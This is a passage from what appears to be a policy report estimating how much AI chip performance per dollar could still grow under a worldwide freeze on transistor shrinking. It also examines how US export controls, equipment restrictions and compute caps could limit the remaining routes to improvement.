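Other differences make progress at a fixed node look easier than it would be in a worldwide freeze. SMIC's node is not completely fixed, although its density has risen only 20% over several years. Huawei can also learn from more advanced companies. According to Caixin, LogicFolding resembles a stacking method that TSMC proposed in 2018 and put into mass production in 2022. In a worldwide freeze, somebody would have to fund the first version of each new idea. This bias is probably modest for stacking, memory and number formats, because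 companies have reasons to develop them whether or not transistors shrink.

Subsidies also make the performance per dollar of Chinese chips at a fixed node look better than it is, because buyers do not pay the full cost. Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips* reports that Hefei's city government provided 80% of CXMT's first 18 billion yuan of investment and supported the company through years of losses. A low price for a Chinese chip may therefore reflect public money as well as good engineering.

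## How much growth the routes could add up to

At a nearly fixed node, Huawei's plan implies that peak performance per dollar will grow by about 7% a year, while Nvidia's step from Hopper to Blackwell brought about 34% a year. Growth under a worldwide freeze would probably fall between the two. Narrowing that range requires an estimate of the routes' combined gains, and multiplying the individual gains together gives a figure that is far too high.

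### Why the gains do not multiply

The formula from *Defying Moore* applies here too. Suppose a chip spends half its time on arithmetic and half on moving data to and from memory. If arithmetic becomes 10 times faster and memory 3 times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5/3) ≈ 4.6.

Multiplying the two gains would have suggested 30, but memory now takes most of the remaining time.

Faster HBM, memory bonded to the logic, weights held in SRAM and analog arrays all shorten the same delay, the wait for a model's weights. A chip that already keeps its weights in SRAM does not benefit from HBM that delivers them faster. Shorter number formats are an exception because they speed up the arithmetic as well as reducing the data to be moved.

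Finally, most routes cost money. A second layer of logic could double a B200's peak speed and raise its production cost by about 17%, which would make peak performance per dollar 1.7 times as high. But a job that spends 60% of its time on arithmetic would run only 1.43 times as fast, so its performance per dollar would be about 1.2 times as high.

### How long each gain could last

Some gains can happen only once, such as Nvidia giving up its profit margin or a factory paying off its equipment. Number formats can be halved only twice more after 4 bits, to 2 bits and then 1.

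Memory, packaging and links could keep improving for longer. Manufacturers' plans for larger packages, taller memory stacks and optical connections run to about 2029, and better yields would lower the cost of all three. Progress would slow as heat, assembly failures and the price of the extra parts became harder to reduce.

Analog and photonic computing might bring a sudden jump or nothing at all. No product of either kind runs a large language model, so counting on them would be a mistake.

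Automated chip design is also uncertain, but it could arrive sooner. Sankaralingam predicts that automatically designed inference chips will offer more than twice the performance per dollar of human-designed ones, and expects the evidence to be available by 2030.

### Low, middle and high cases

No published forecast combines these routes under a node freeze. The three cases below are this report's own calculations, and many of their inputs are judgements, so they give only a rough estimate of the growth. They cover ten years of a freeze at the 5 nm class, starting from a B200 that costs $35,000 and uses $3,400 of electricity over four years.

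| | Today | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 1× | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2× |
| Better circuit design | 1× | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2× |
| Second layer of logic | 1× | 1× | 1.7× | 2× |
| **Arithmetic speed** (the three above multiplied) | 1× | 1.6× | 4.1× | 8× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1× | 2.75× | 5× | 10× |
| **Memory speed** (bandwidth × number formats) | 1× | 3.6× | 8× | 20× |
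| **Link speed** | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| Production cost of the chip | $6,400 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Price as a multiple of production cost | 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Extra cost of optical links | – | – | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Electricity over four years | $3,400 | $4,100 | $6,800 | $10,200 |
| **Lifetime cost** | $38,400 | $44,100 | $45,800 | $43,200 |

The low case mostly uses technology that customers can already buy. Nvidia's Rubin chips have 2.75 times the B200's memory bandwidth and twice its link speed, though on a finer node. The high case assumes memory bonded to logic, two layers of logic running at full speed, and the doubling that Sankaralingam predicts. *Defying Moore* is the best guide to the design factor in the middle case. It attributes a 1.7-fold saving in chip area to specialisation, though only in simulation.

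Production cost rises in every case because better memory and extra logic add more than cheaper wafers and higher yields save. Nvidia would lose money if it charged much less than twice the production cost. The cost estimate for optical links assumes that their cost per bit falls as fast as their speed rises. The estimates exclude servers and buildings.

The cases also need an estimate of where the time goes. For training, they assume 60% on arithmetic, 20% on memory and 20% on links between chips. For inference, they assume 20%, 60% and 20%, in line with the conclusion of *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that memory is the main constraint on such work. The middle case for training is then

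speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.6/4.1 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/4) ≈ 4.5

gain per dollar = 4.5 × $38,400 ÷ $45,800 ≈ 3.8.

| Gain after ten years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, speed per chip | 1.9× | 4.5× | 9.1× |
| Training, work per dollar of lifetime cost | 1.6× | 3.8× | 8.1× |
| *Average growth per year* | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| Inference, speed per chip | 2.5× | 5.7× | 12.5× |
| Inference, work per dollar of lifetime cost | 2.2× | 4.8× | 11× |
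| *Average growth per year* | 8% | 17% | 27% |

Multiplying all the improvements in the middle case, including the lower margin, would have given about 150.

The gains depend heavily on profit margins. If Nvidia kept its present markup, the middle-case gains would fall from 3.8 to 2.4 for training and from 4.8 to 3.1 for inference. A breakthrough in analog computing would matter less than its developers' figures suggest. Even if it removed all the remaining memory time in the high case, the gain for inference would rise only from 11 to about 18, because arithmetic and links would take as long as before.

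The division of time is the weakest assumption. A company that serves one user at a time would gain more from better memory than in these cases, and one that trains small models on a few chips would gain less from better links.

### Comparison with the trend

At 49% a year, performance per dollar rises 54-fold in ten years. Even a tenfold gain equals less than six years of that trend. The middle cases equal about three years for training and four for inference.

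The gap remains across Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the trend, 36% to 66% a year, which implies a rise of between 22-fold and 159-fold over ten years. The rate also fits a longer period. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 of 2025 offers 37 times as much peak performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, which is again about 49% a year.

The comparison is inexact because the trend measures peak speed and purchase price. The trend also excludes gains from shorter number formats, which the cases include, so a like-for-like gap in arithmetic performance would be wider.

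A node freeze would affect memory-bound work differently, because bandwidth per dollar has grown so slowly. Across all of Nvidia's data centre chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, which would compound to a 31-fold rise over ten years. Bandwidth per dollar grew at most 8% a year, which would only about double it over the same period. Under a freeze, even the low case gives 2.4 times as much bandwidth per dollar of lifetime cost. A freeze might therefore not slow memory-bound inference at all, though it would slow training a great deal.

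Growth would probably look normal at first. If Nvidia repeated its 2.3-fold gain from Hopper to Blackwell in the first three years of a freeze, the middle case for training would leave only a 1.6-fold gain for the next seven years, or about 7% a year. Someone who judged the freeze after three years could easily conclude that it had failed.

Growth would then come more from manufacturing than from design. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that wafer costs fall by 22% with each doubling of cumulative output. If chip costs fell at that rate and cumulative output doubled every four years, chips would still get about 6% cheaper each year, though this would be a marked slowdown.

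Total computing power could still grow much faster than this, because companies can buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves about 3.4 for larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the hardware.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, projects that training systems could grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. It projects that the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years if budgets stopped growing and progress depended on price-performance gains of 40% a year. At the middle case's 14% a year, that increase would take 57 years, assuming the routes could supply gains for that long. A node freeze would therefore have its greatest effect after spending levels off.

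### Cotra's forecast of 2020

The trend might also slow without a freeze. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate in 2020 when the computation needed for "transformative" AI would become affordable. As *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her forecast, operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, after a millionfold improvement. She also listed improvements that could together bring a 144-fold gain in about 20 years:

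The factor of 144 is the product of 3 from transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, 2 from spreading research costs over more years, 2 from spreading the purchase price over more years, and 2 from economies of scale and optimisation.

Excluding the transistors' contribution leaves a factor of 48, or about 21% a year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's explanation that replacing 16-bit numbers with 8-bit ones would account for a factor of 2 in that gain. AI companies have now made that switch, so the remaining gain is a factor of 24, or about 17% a year, which is between the middle and high cases for training.

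The three cases leave out an effect on Cotra's list, which is that buyers have less reason to replace their chips if new ones are only slightly better. Using each chip for eight years instead of four, if the hardware lasted that long, would be another one-time gain. It would raise the middle case from 3.8 to 6.6 for training and from 4.8 to 8.4 for inference.

Cotra called her hardware estimates the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and had not interviewed any hardware experts. They look too cautious so far, because a doubling every 2.5 years, or 16-fold growth per decade, is well below the recent pace. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected even less in 2022, with median answers that implied a doubling every 4.1 years, or about fivefold growth per decade. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar report that many of them had used outdated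 prices and predicted future costs higher than what buyers were already paying.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions held up well, though her central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. The record on hardware is a reason to allow for growth above the high case.

### Forecasts based on transistor limits

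Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) examined how fast graphics processors could become once transistors stopped shrinking. It fitted a model to 1,948 processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that two variables, transistor size and the number of cores, explained nearly all the progress. The model assumed that shrinking would end between about 3 and 0.7 nanometres, with a median date of 2030. Designers could then keep adding cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each.

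A node freeze would bring the first of those dates forward to the present. In Epoch AI's data, processors used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million transistors per core, while the lowest figure for any processor was 600,000. If AI chips could match that figure without losing speed per core, the same number of transistors would make four times as many cores. That is about the same gain as in the middle case for arithmetic, which reaches 4.1 times by other means.

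Epoch AI projected a final speed of between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Blackwell chips do about 0.8 × 10^14, just below that range. But the projection excludes tensor cores, which do most AI computation. With them, a B200 already does more than 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It also leaves out stacked chips, so the projection is a better guide to when shrinking might end than to how fast AI chips could become.

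Epoch AI also cites a 2021 estimate by the online writer Veedrac that transistor density could still rise 20-fold, or 100-fold if chipmakers learned to stack logic with little overhead. Blackwell's dies are only about twice as dense as those of the A100, the leading chip in 2021, so most of the 20-fold gain is still to come. A node freeze would rule out the rest of that gain but allow the further fivefold gain from stacking. The stacked layers would still need silicon, so performance per dollar would rise by less than density.

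These estimates suggest that transistors may stop shrinking around 2030 even without a freeze. If so, the 54-fold gain is the wrong baseline for most of the decade, and a freeze would prevent less progress than the comparison with the trend implies. However, earlier predictions that shrinking was about to end have often been wrong.

### Energy limits of silicon

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy a conventional silicon chip could use. (CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all digital chips.) They counted the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging the wires between them:

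energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × W × V².

Q is the energy to switch one transistor and N is the number that switch in each operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, W is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues chose a range for each quantity and drew many random combinations. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. That is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, after adjusting for its use of numbers with more bits, with a rough range of 50 to 1,000 times.

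Much of that improvement depends on shorter wires and lower voltages, which a node freeze would make harder to achieve. The paper puts the wire per transistor in present chips at about 240 nanometres, and assumes it could fall to between 12.5 and 190. Keeping it at 240, with today's capacitance and 0.7 volts, and taking 300 wires per operation, the middle of the paper's range, gives

1 ÷ (2 × 10^−10 × 240 × 10^−9 × 300 × 0.7²) ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 operations per joule.

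This is a thirty-third of the original estimate. It allows a gain of about 6 times over the H100 on the paper's own comparison, or 15 times over the B300's 4-bit arithmetic. The true limit would be somewhat lower, because this calculation ignores the transistors. The middle and high cases need each joule to do between 2 and 4 times as much work as today, so they would use up much of the available gain.

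Basic physics sets a more distant limit. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the minimum energy for a reliable switch at about 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^−18 joules), compared with about 24 attojoules to charge one wire in the calculation above. Neural networks could go below that minimum because they tolerate some errors. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold with present technology and about a millionfold in principle. The 100-fold figure is based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that estimate.

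### Why power could become the limit before cost

Electricity would make up a larger share of the cost of computing as chips became cheaper. Ho and colleagues put the cost of an H100 at $30,000 and its power for five years at about $3,000. If hardware became 10 times cheaper for the same work but used as much energy as before, the total would fall from about $33,000 to $6,000, only a 5.5-fold gain. Even free hardware would bring only an 11-fold gain, and any further gain would require chips that used less energy or cheaper electricity.

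Data centres could run short of power well before then. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per chip rose by 62% a year while maximum power rose by less than 5%. Under a freeze, designers would lose one of the main ways to keep power down. In the middle case for training, each chip does 4.5 times as much work but uses twice the power. An operator with a fixed grid connection could do only 2.3 times as much work, although each dollar would buy 3.8 times as much. The operator could build another site, but Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

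How much energy a freeze would waste depends on the node at which it happens. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a circuit from 12 nm to 5 nm cuts its power by 57%, but that moving it from 5 nm to 3 nm saves nothing more. If so, a freeze at 12 nm would leave circuits using more than twice the power they would need at 5 nm for the same work, while a freeze at 5 nm would give up little efficiency in the next generation.

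Heat would limit the chips, especially those with two layers of logic. To reduce it, designers could run chips more slowly at a lower voltage, as Dally's test chip did. The extra silicon this needs is poor value at today's prices, but it would be better value if a long freeze made silicon cheap and power scarce.

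## Which routes a freeze would also have to cover

In the middle case, a dollar buys 3.8 times as much training and 4.8 times as much inference after ten years of a node freeze. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to restrict some of the other routes too. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. A freeze should keep a given amount of AI computing expensive.
2. A rule about logic nodes alone leaves large gains in performance per dollar.
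3. Governments can block those gains at identifiable points, such as a factory, a tool or a part.
4. Blocking them costs less than it secures.

### Whether the remaining gains matter

Price may be the wrong thing to control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 3.8-fold hardware gain over ten years equals about 15 months of algorithmic progress. If algorithms keep improving that fast, restricting more hardware would hardly change when dangerous systems became affordable. This objection is weaker against plans like MIRI's, which also restrict algorithm research, because hardware would then account for more of the remaining progress.

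One could also argue that governments can tolerate these gains, though large, because they are finite. On the 49% trend, computing would become ten times cheaper in about six years. At the middle case's 14%, it would take almost 18 years, if the routes could supply gains for that long, and a freeze would achieve much of its purpose by tripling the wait.

Governments could also allow for the gains in advance by starting the treaty with a lower limit. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and a cluster of that size needs about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations. If the $500,000 spent on that cluster bought 3.8 times as much computing, the time would fall to just over six months. With the high case's 8.1-fold gain, it would fall to three months.

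This argument is stronger for training than for memory-bound inference, which a node freeze might not slow at all. It is also stronger for a long freeze than a short one, because the gains would probably come early.

### Export limits and the chips designed around them

US export controls are the best evidence on whether governments can write hardware limits that stay effective. They restrict sales to China and some other countries rather than production, but their drafters, like those of a freeze, must decide what to measure.

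The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the first version of the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A fast chip needed an export licence if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between chips. It cut the A100's from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the A800, and later cut the H100's by about half to make the H800, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*.

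In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the limit on connection speed, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with two measures. One is TPP, which the rule counts in trillions, so that 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second score 4,800. The other is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. A data centre chip falls into the strictest category if

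TPP ≥ 4,800, or TPP ≥ 1,600 and TPP ÷ area ≥ 5.92.

The density limit is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips. Without it, as SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* describes, a supercomputer could use chips that each stay below the performance limit but together exceed it. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that the Bureau set the density limit just below the A100's density of 6.04. A lower category, with lighter rules, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

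Nvidia soon had three more chips for China. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limits it stays just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 uses the same full-size die as the H100 but runs at much lower speed. The H100's total processing performance score is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. Yet SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* reported that one of the three new chips ran language models over 20% faster than an H100. That chip was almost certainly the H20, whose memory moves 4 terabytes per second, about 20% more than the H100's.

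The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes Chinese orders for more than 1.3 million H20s worth over $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. A dollar spent on H20s bought about a third as much peak performance as a dollar spent on H100s at $26,000 each, but 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth. The export limits had made training more expensive for Chinese buyers but left decode cheap, because decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

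The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) next added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that they also cover many stacks made outside the United States. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack or its package. At that limit, a stack of 110 square millimetres needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 220 gigabytes per second, so HBM2 needs one but the first generation of HBM does not. An exception in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* permits some sales of stacks below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

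The HBM controls came too late to stop stockpiling. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks in the few months before the controls took effect. The controls also do not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still put HBM in the H20.

The same package of rules contains the closest thing to a legal definition of a node. According to Holland & Knight (2024), "advanced-node" chips include logic at 16/14 nm or finer, or with non-planar transistors (ones that rise above the silicon surface). They also include flash memory with 128 or more layers, and DRAM with cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than about 526 million cells per square millimetre. The memory definitions don't use node names, and the flash limit is already a limit on stacking.

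By Epoch AI's account, Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security then placed new requirements on factories in January 2025. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or finer belongs in the strictest category. The factory can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if the factory or an approved packaging company certifies that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

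A year later the government relaxed its policy. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau now considers licences for China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. The TPP threshold is more than four times the 2023 limit. For any given chip, an exporter may ship China at most half as much as it ships to American customers, and the Bureau may measure this in units or total performance.

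The government changed what it measured or the limit it set at least four times within 39 months. A worldwide freeze would give chipmakers even stronger reasons to design around its limits, because no unrestricted market would remain. But smugglers would have no legally made chips above the limit to divert.

### Testing limits on hard cases

The table shows how three chips and a cluster would fare if a freeze applied limits like these to every chip made anywhere. The 14 nm chip is imaginary, with the speed, area and transistor count of Nvidia's V100 but SRAM instead of HBM. The Ascend 950PR has no HBM and two 400-square-millimetre dies made on SMIC's N+3 process, which the table treats as 7 nm. The limit of 50 billion transistors per die is only an example.

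| Limit | 14 nm chip with SRAM | Ascend 950PR | Nvidia H20 | 8,192 of the 14 nm chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No node finer than 7 nm | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| 50 billion transistors per die | allowed (21) | allowed (45) | forbidden (80) | allowed |
| 30 billion transistors per package | allowed (21) | forbidden (90) | forbidden (80) | allowed |
| No HBM | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
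| TPP below 4,800 | allowed (2,000) | forbidden (8,000) | allowed (2,368) | allowed |
| TPP per mm² below 5.92 | allowed (2.5) | forbidden (10) | allowed (2.9) | allowed |
| DRAM bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s | allowed (0) | allowed (1.6) | allowed (4.0) | allowed |
| Total computing of 16 H100s | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden (about 1,000) |

The 14 nm chip stays within every limit on single chips. If optical links joined 8,192 of these chips and the cluster ran at half its peak speed, it would reach 10^24 operations in just over three weeks. Using old silicon would not be prohibitively expensive. At the prices Graening and colleagues give, the eight dies needed to match one H100's peak would cost about $365 before accounting for defects, compared with about $200 for the H100's die. The larger penalty is electricity, since eight V100s draw 2.4 kilowatts.

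The two-die chip shows why a limit should apply to the package. If Huawei sold each half of the 950PR as a separate chip, each would pass the TPP limit at 4,000, but its density would still be 10. A density limit therefore prevents designers from escaping a TPP limit by splitting a chip. It doesn't restrict stacked logic, because a second layer doubles both the TPP and the silicon area, so density stays the same. Only the limits on TPP or transistors per package would restrict stacking.

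A limit on TPP would not restrict shorter number formats, because they do not raise a chip's TPP. A limit on operations per second would count the extra speed, but it would treat a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one.

A limit on DRAM bandwidth would not cover SRAM. Groq 3 moves 150 terabytes per second to and from its SRAM, but this would count as zero under the limit. Including SRAM would create a different problem, because ordinary processors also use it for their caches.

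Taalas's hardwired HC1 would be hard to classify. To produce 17,000 tokens per second with 8 billion weights, it performs about 2.7 × 10^14 operations per second. Even if each counted as 8-bit, the TPP would be about 2,200 and the density below 3, so the chip could stay under both limits unless its theoretical peak is much higher. It is also unclear whether the export rule covers analog chips. The rule lists "in-memory processors" but applies only to chips with "digital processing units", and an analog array multiplies with electric current.

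Only a limit on total computing power stops the cluster, and the 2022 export rules already contain one. They define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large house.

That definition has two weaknesses for AI. Optical links work over hundreds of metres, so an operator could spread the same chips over a larger space. Also, a system whose chips handled only 8-bit and 4-bit numbers would have no 32-bit or 64-bit speed to count. The limit also needs enforcement. The Institute for Progress says that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, has already installed H20s in a facility that very likely breaches it.

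### Suppliers and tools for each route

Limits on finished chips are easier to enforce when a few companies supply something that every such chip needs, so the table compares the routes on that basis. Each gain is the middle case's ten-year factor for the part of the work that the route speeds up. The last column covers US export controls.

| Route | Gain | Main suppliers | Other uses of the tools or parts | Does the finished chip reveal it? | Present controls |
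|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM and memory bonded to logic | 5× | three large memory makers, with China's CXMT starting | ordinary DRAM, flash | yes, once opened | stacks above 2 GB/s per mm² |
| Stacked logic | 1.7× | three leading makers of bonding machines | flash, phone chips | yes, in a cross-section | most bonding tools uncontrolled |
| Larger packages | modest per dollar | TSMC, Intel and large Chinese assembly firms | server processors | yes | transistors per package |
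| Optical links | 4× | many module makers | all data centre networks | yes, from the fibre connections | none on link speed since 2023 |
| Shorter number formats | 1.6× | any chip designer | none needed | yes, from speed tests | none, because TPP is unaffected |
| Better circuit design | 1.5× | any chip designer | design software for all chips | only partly | design technology for controlled chips |
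| Analog and photonic computing | uncertain | laboratories and small firms using old factories | sensors, wireless, optics | yes | unclear for analog circuits |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) looks like the easiest route to restrict. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and an inspector can recognise the stacks. But the same companies make the memory in ordinary computers, so closing a factory would hurt many other customers. Inspectors would therefore have to check what each factory makes.

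The key machines for bonding stacked logic also come from only a few companies. Epoch AI names EV Group as the key maker of machines that bond whole wafers, and Besi and Applied Materials as the makers of machines that bond single dies. Yet current controls don't cover most of these machines.

| Step in making a bonded stack | Does the US control the tools? |
|---|---|
| Etching holes through the silicon | partly (Lam Research's tools but not Tokyo Electron's) |
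| Filling the holes with copper | yes |
| Thinning the wafers | limited restrictions |
| Cutting out the dies | no |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | no |
| Bonding wafer to wafer | no |
| Bonding die to wafer | no |
| Measuring alignment and finding defects | no |

According to Epoch AI, the uncontrolled steps are enough for two layers, while the controlled steps matter more for higher yields and for three or more layers. Chinese customers appear to be buying while they can. They accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, though Besi also sells products other than bonding machines. The Chinese company Naura presented its own bonder in March 2026, so this point of control may not last.

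A bill in Congress would close part of the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would cover all tools that etch or fill holes through silicon, however well they perform. It does not name bonding machines, but officials would have to add any tool that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume at comparable quality. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States extended its own to their exports. The Act would expire after five years, which is short for a freeze.

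The bill would also ban foreign companies from servicing machines in China's advanced factories. This could matter for a freeze because a sales ban doesn't affect machines that factories already own. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who think the machines could stop working within a year without the makers' engineers. But it also says that most of those engineers are Chinese and could keep working for the factories, and that unauthorised suppliers sell spare parts. China's own etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, but its lithography machines are not. Controls on tools for stacking would therefore be weaker than controls on tools for finer nodes.

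Chip design is the hardest route for a freeze to cover because it needs no special factory. Engineers anywhere can improve a circuit with ordinary design software, and AI could reduce the number of engineers required. To limit AI research, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and the small number of people with the skills, which they put at thousands or tens of thousands. Chip design would need similar supervision of people who also design chips for cars and phones.

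The best remaining checkpoint is the factory, which cannot make a chip without the designer's layout file. The 2025 foundry rule already allows factories to estimate a chip's transistor count from that file. An inspector could also use the file to look for larger arrays of multipliers. But factory inspections would not catch software improvements, and in the test that Epoch AI cites, software alone made a nearly fivefold difference on the same rack.

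### What a wider freeze would add

The middle case gives a rough idea of how much each extra restriction would achieve. It assumes a chip costs $6,400 to make without the restricted improvements and sells for three times its production cost. A second logic layer adds $1,100 to production and $3,400 to the electricity bill, better memory adds $2,500 to production, and optical links add $9,000. Designers can still shorten number formats and improve circuits, and they leave out any permitted improvement that does not pay for itself.

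If a freeze blocks stacked logic, faster memory and faster links together, the gain for training is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.6/2.4 + 0.2/1.6 + 0.2/1) ≈ 1.7

gain per dollar = 1.74 × $38,400 ÷ $22,600 ≈ 3.0.

| What the freeze covers | Training per dollar after ten years | Inference per dollar after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Logic nodes only | 3.8× | 4.8× |
| Nodes and stacked logic | 3.0× | 4.7× |
| Nodes and faster memory | 3.1× | 2.6× |
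| Nodes and faster links | 3.0× | 3.6× |
| All of these | 3.0× | 2.6× |

For training, blocking all three routes achieves no more than blocking one. Most of the remaining gain comes from lower profit margins, shorter number formats and better circuits, which controls on tools and parts cannot prevent. The restrictions matter more for inference, where blocking faster memory alone removes nearly half the gain. They would also matter more if the routes turned out better than expected. In the high case, blocking all three would cut the ten-year gain from 8.1 to 5.3 for training and from 11 to 4.3 for inference.

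These figures make the premise about costs hard to defend for training. A wider freeze would only reduce a 3.8-fold gain to a threefold one, but it would deny better memory and links to everyone, including hospitals and laboratories whose work a treaty would permit. It would also need a large bureaucracy. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its first chip controls to add 1,600 licence applications a year, mostly for one country.

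Governments would have a stronger case for restricting memory bandwidth, starting with HBM, if the danger lies in running very large numbers of AI systems. They would also have to restrict large amounts of SRAM, or designers would turn to SRAM-based chips like Groq's.

Blocking only faster links would lower the gain by about a fifth for training and a quarter for inference. But optical links also let many weak chips work as one system, and a limit on system size would address that directly.

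### Monitoring factories and capping total computing

Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would monitor the production of logic and HBM as well as packaging and assembly, so the plan doesn't have to choose among the routes. The notes on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* add key inputs to the list of things to monitor, such as the most advanced lithography machines. Factories could keep working, and inspectors would track the chips to their owners.

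The notes argue that this would cause little disruption to other industries, because inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix circuits. They acknowledge that designs will change, and some already have. Half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 have no HBM, and neither do the chips from Groq and Taalas. Inspectors would miss all of these if they checked only for HBM, so they would also have to examine the logic dies.

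The draft is stricter about trade in manufacturing equipment than about trade in chips. A chip is useful for a few years, while a factory could supply a country with chips long after the country left the treaty. The same reasoning favours controlling bonding machines early, before many factories have them.

A cap on total computing also has the advantage of working regardless of how a chip became faster. If better packaging doubled a chip's TPP, its owner could keep only half as many of those chips under the cap. The cap would also have to cover rented computing. Scher and colleagues would monitor the large data centres that rent it out. The 2026 US licences require exporters to identify certain remote users.

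But better chips make a cap harder to enforce. Eight B200s exceed the computing power of 16 H100s, and so do two of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Two chips fit in a single server and are far easier to hide than 16. A cap this low would therefore work best with a second limit, on the TPP of each package. Anyone breaking the cap would then need more packages, electricity and space, which would give inspectors a better chance of detecting the violation.
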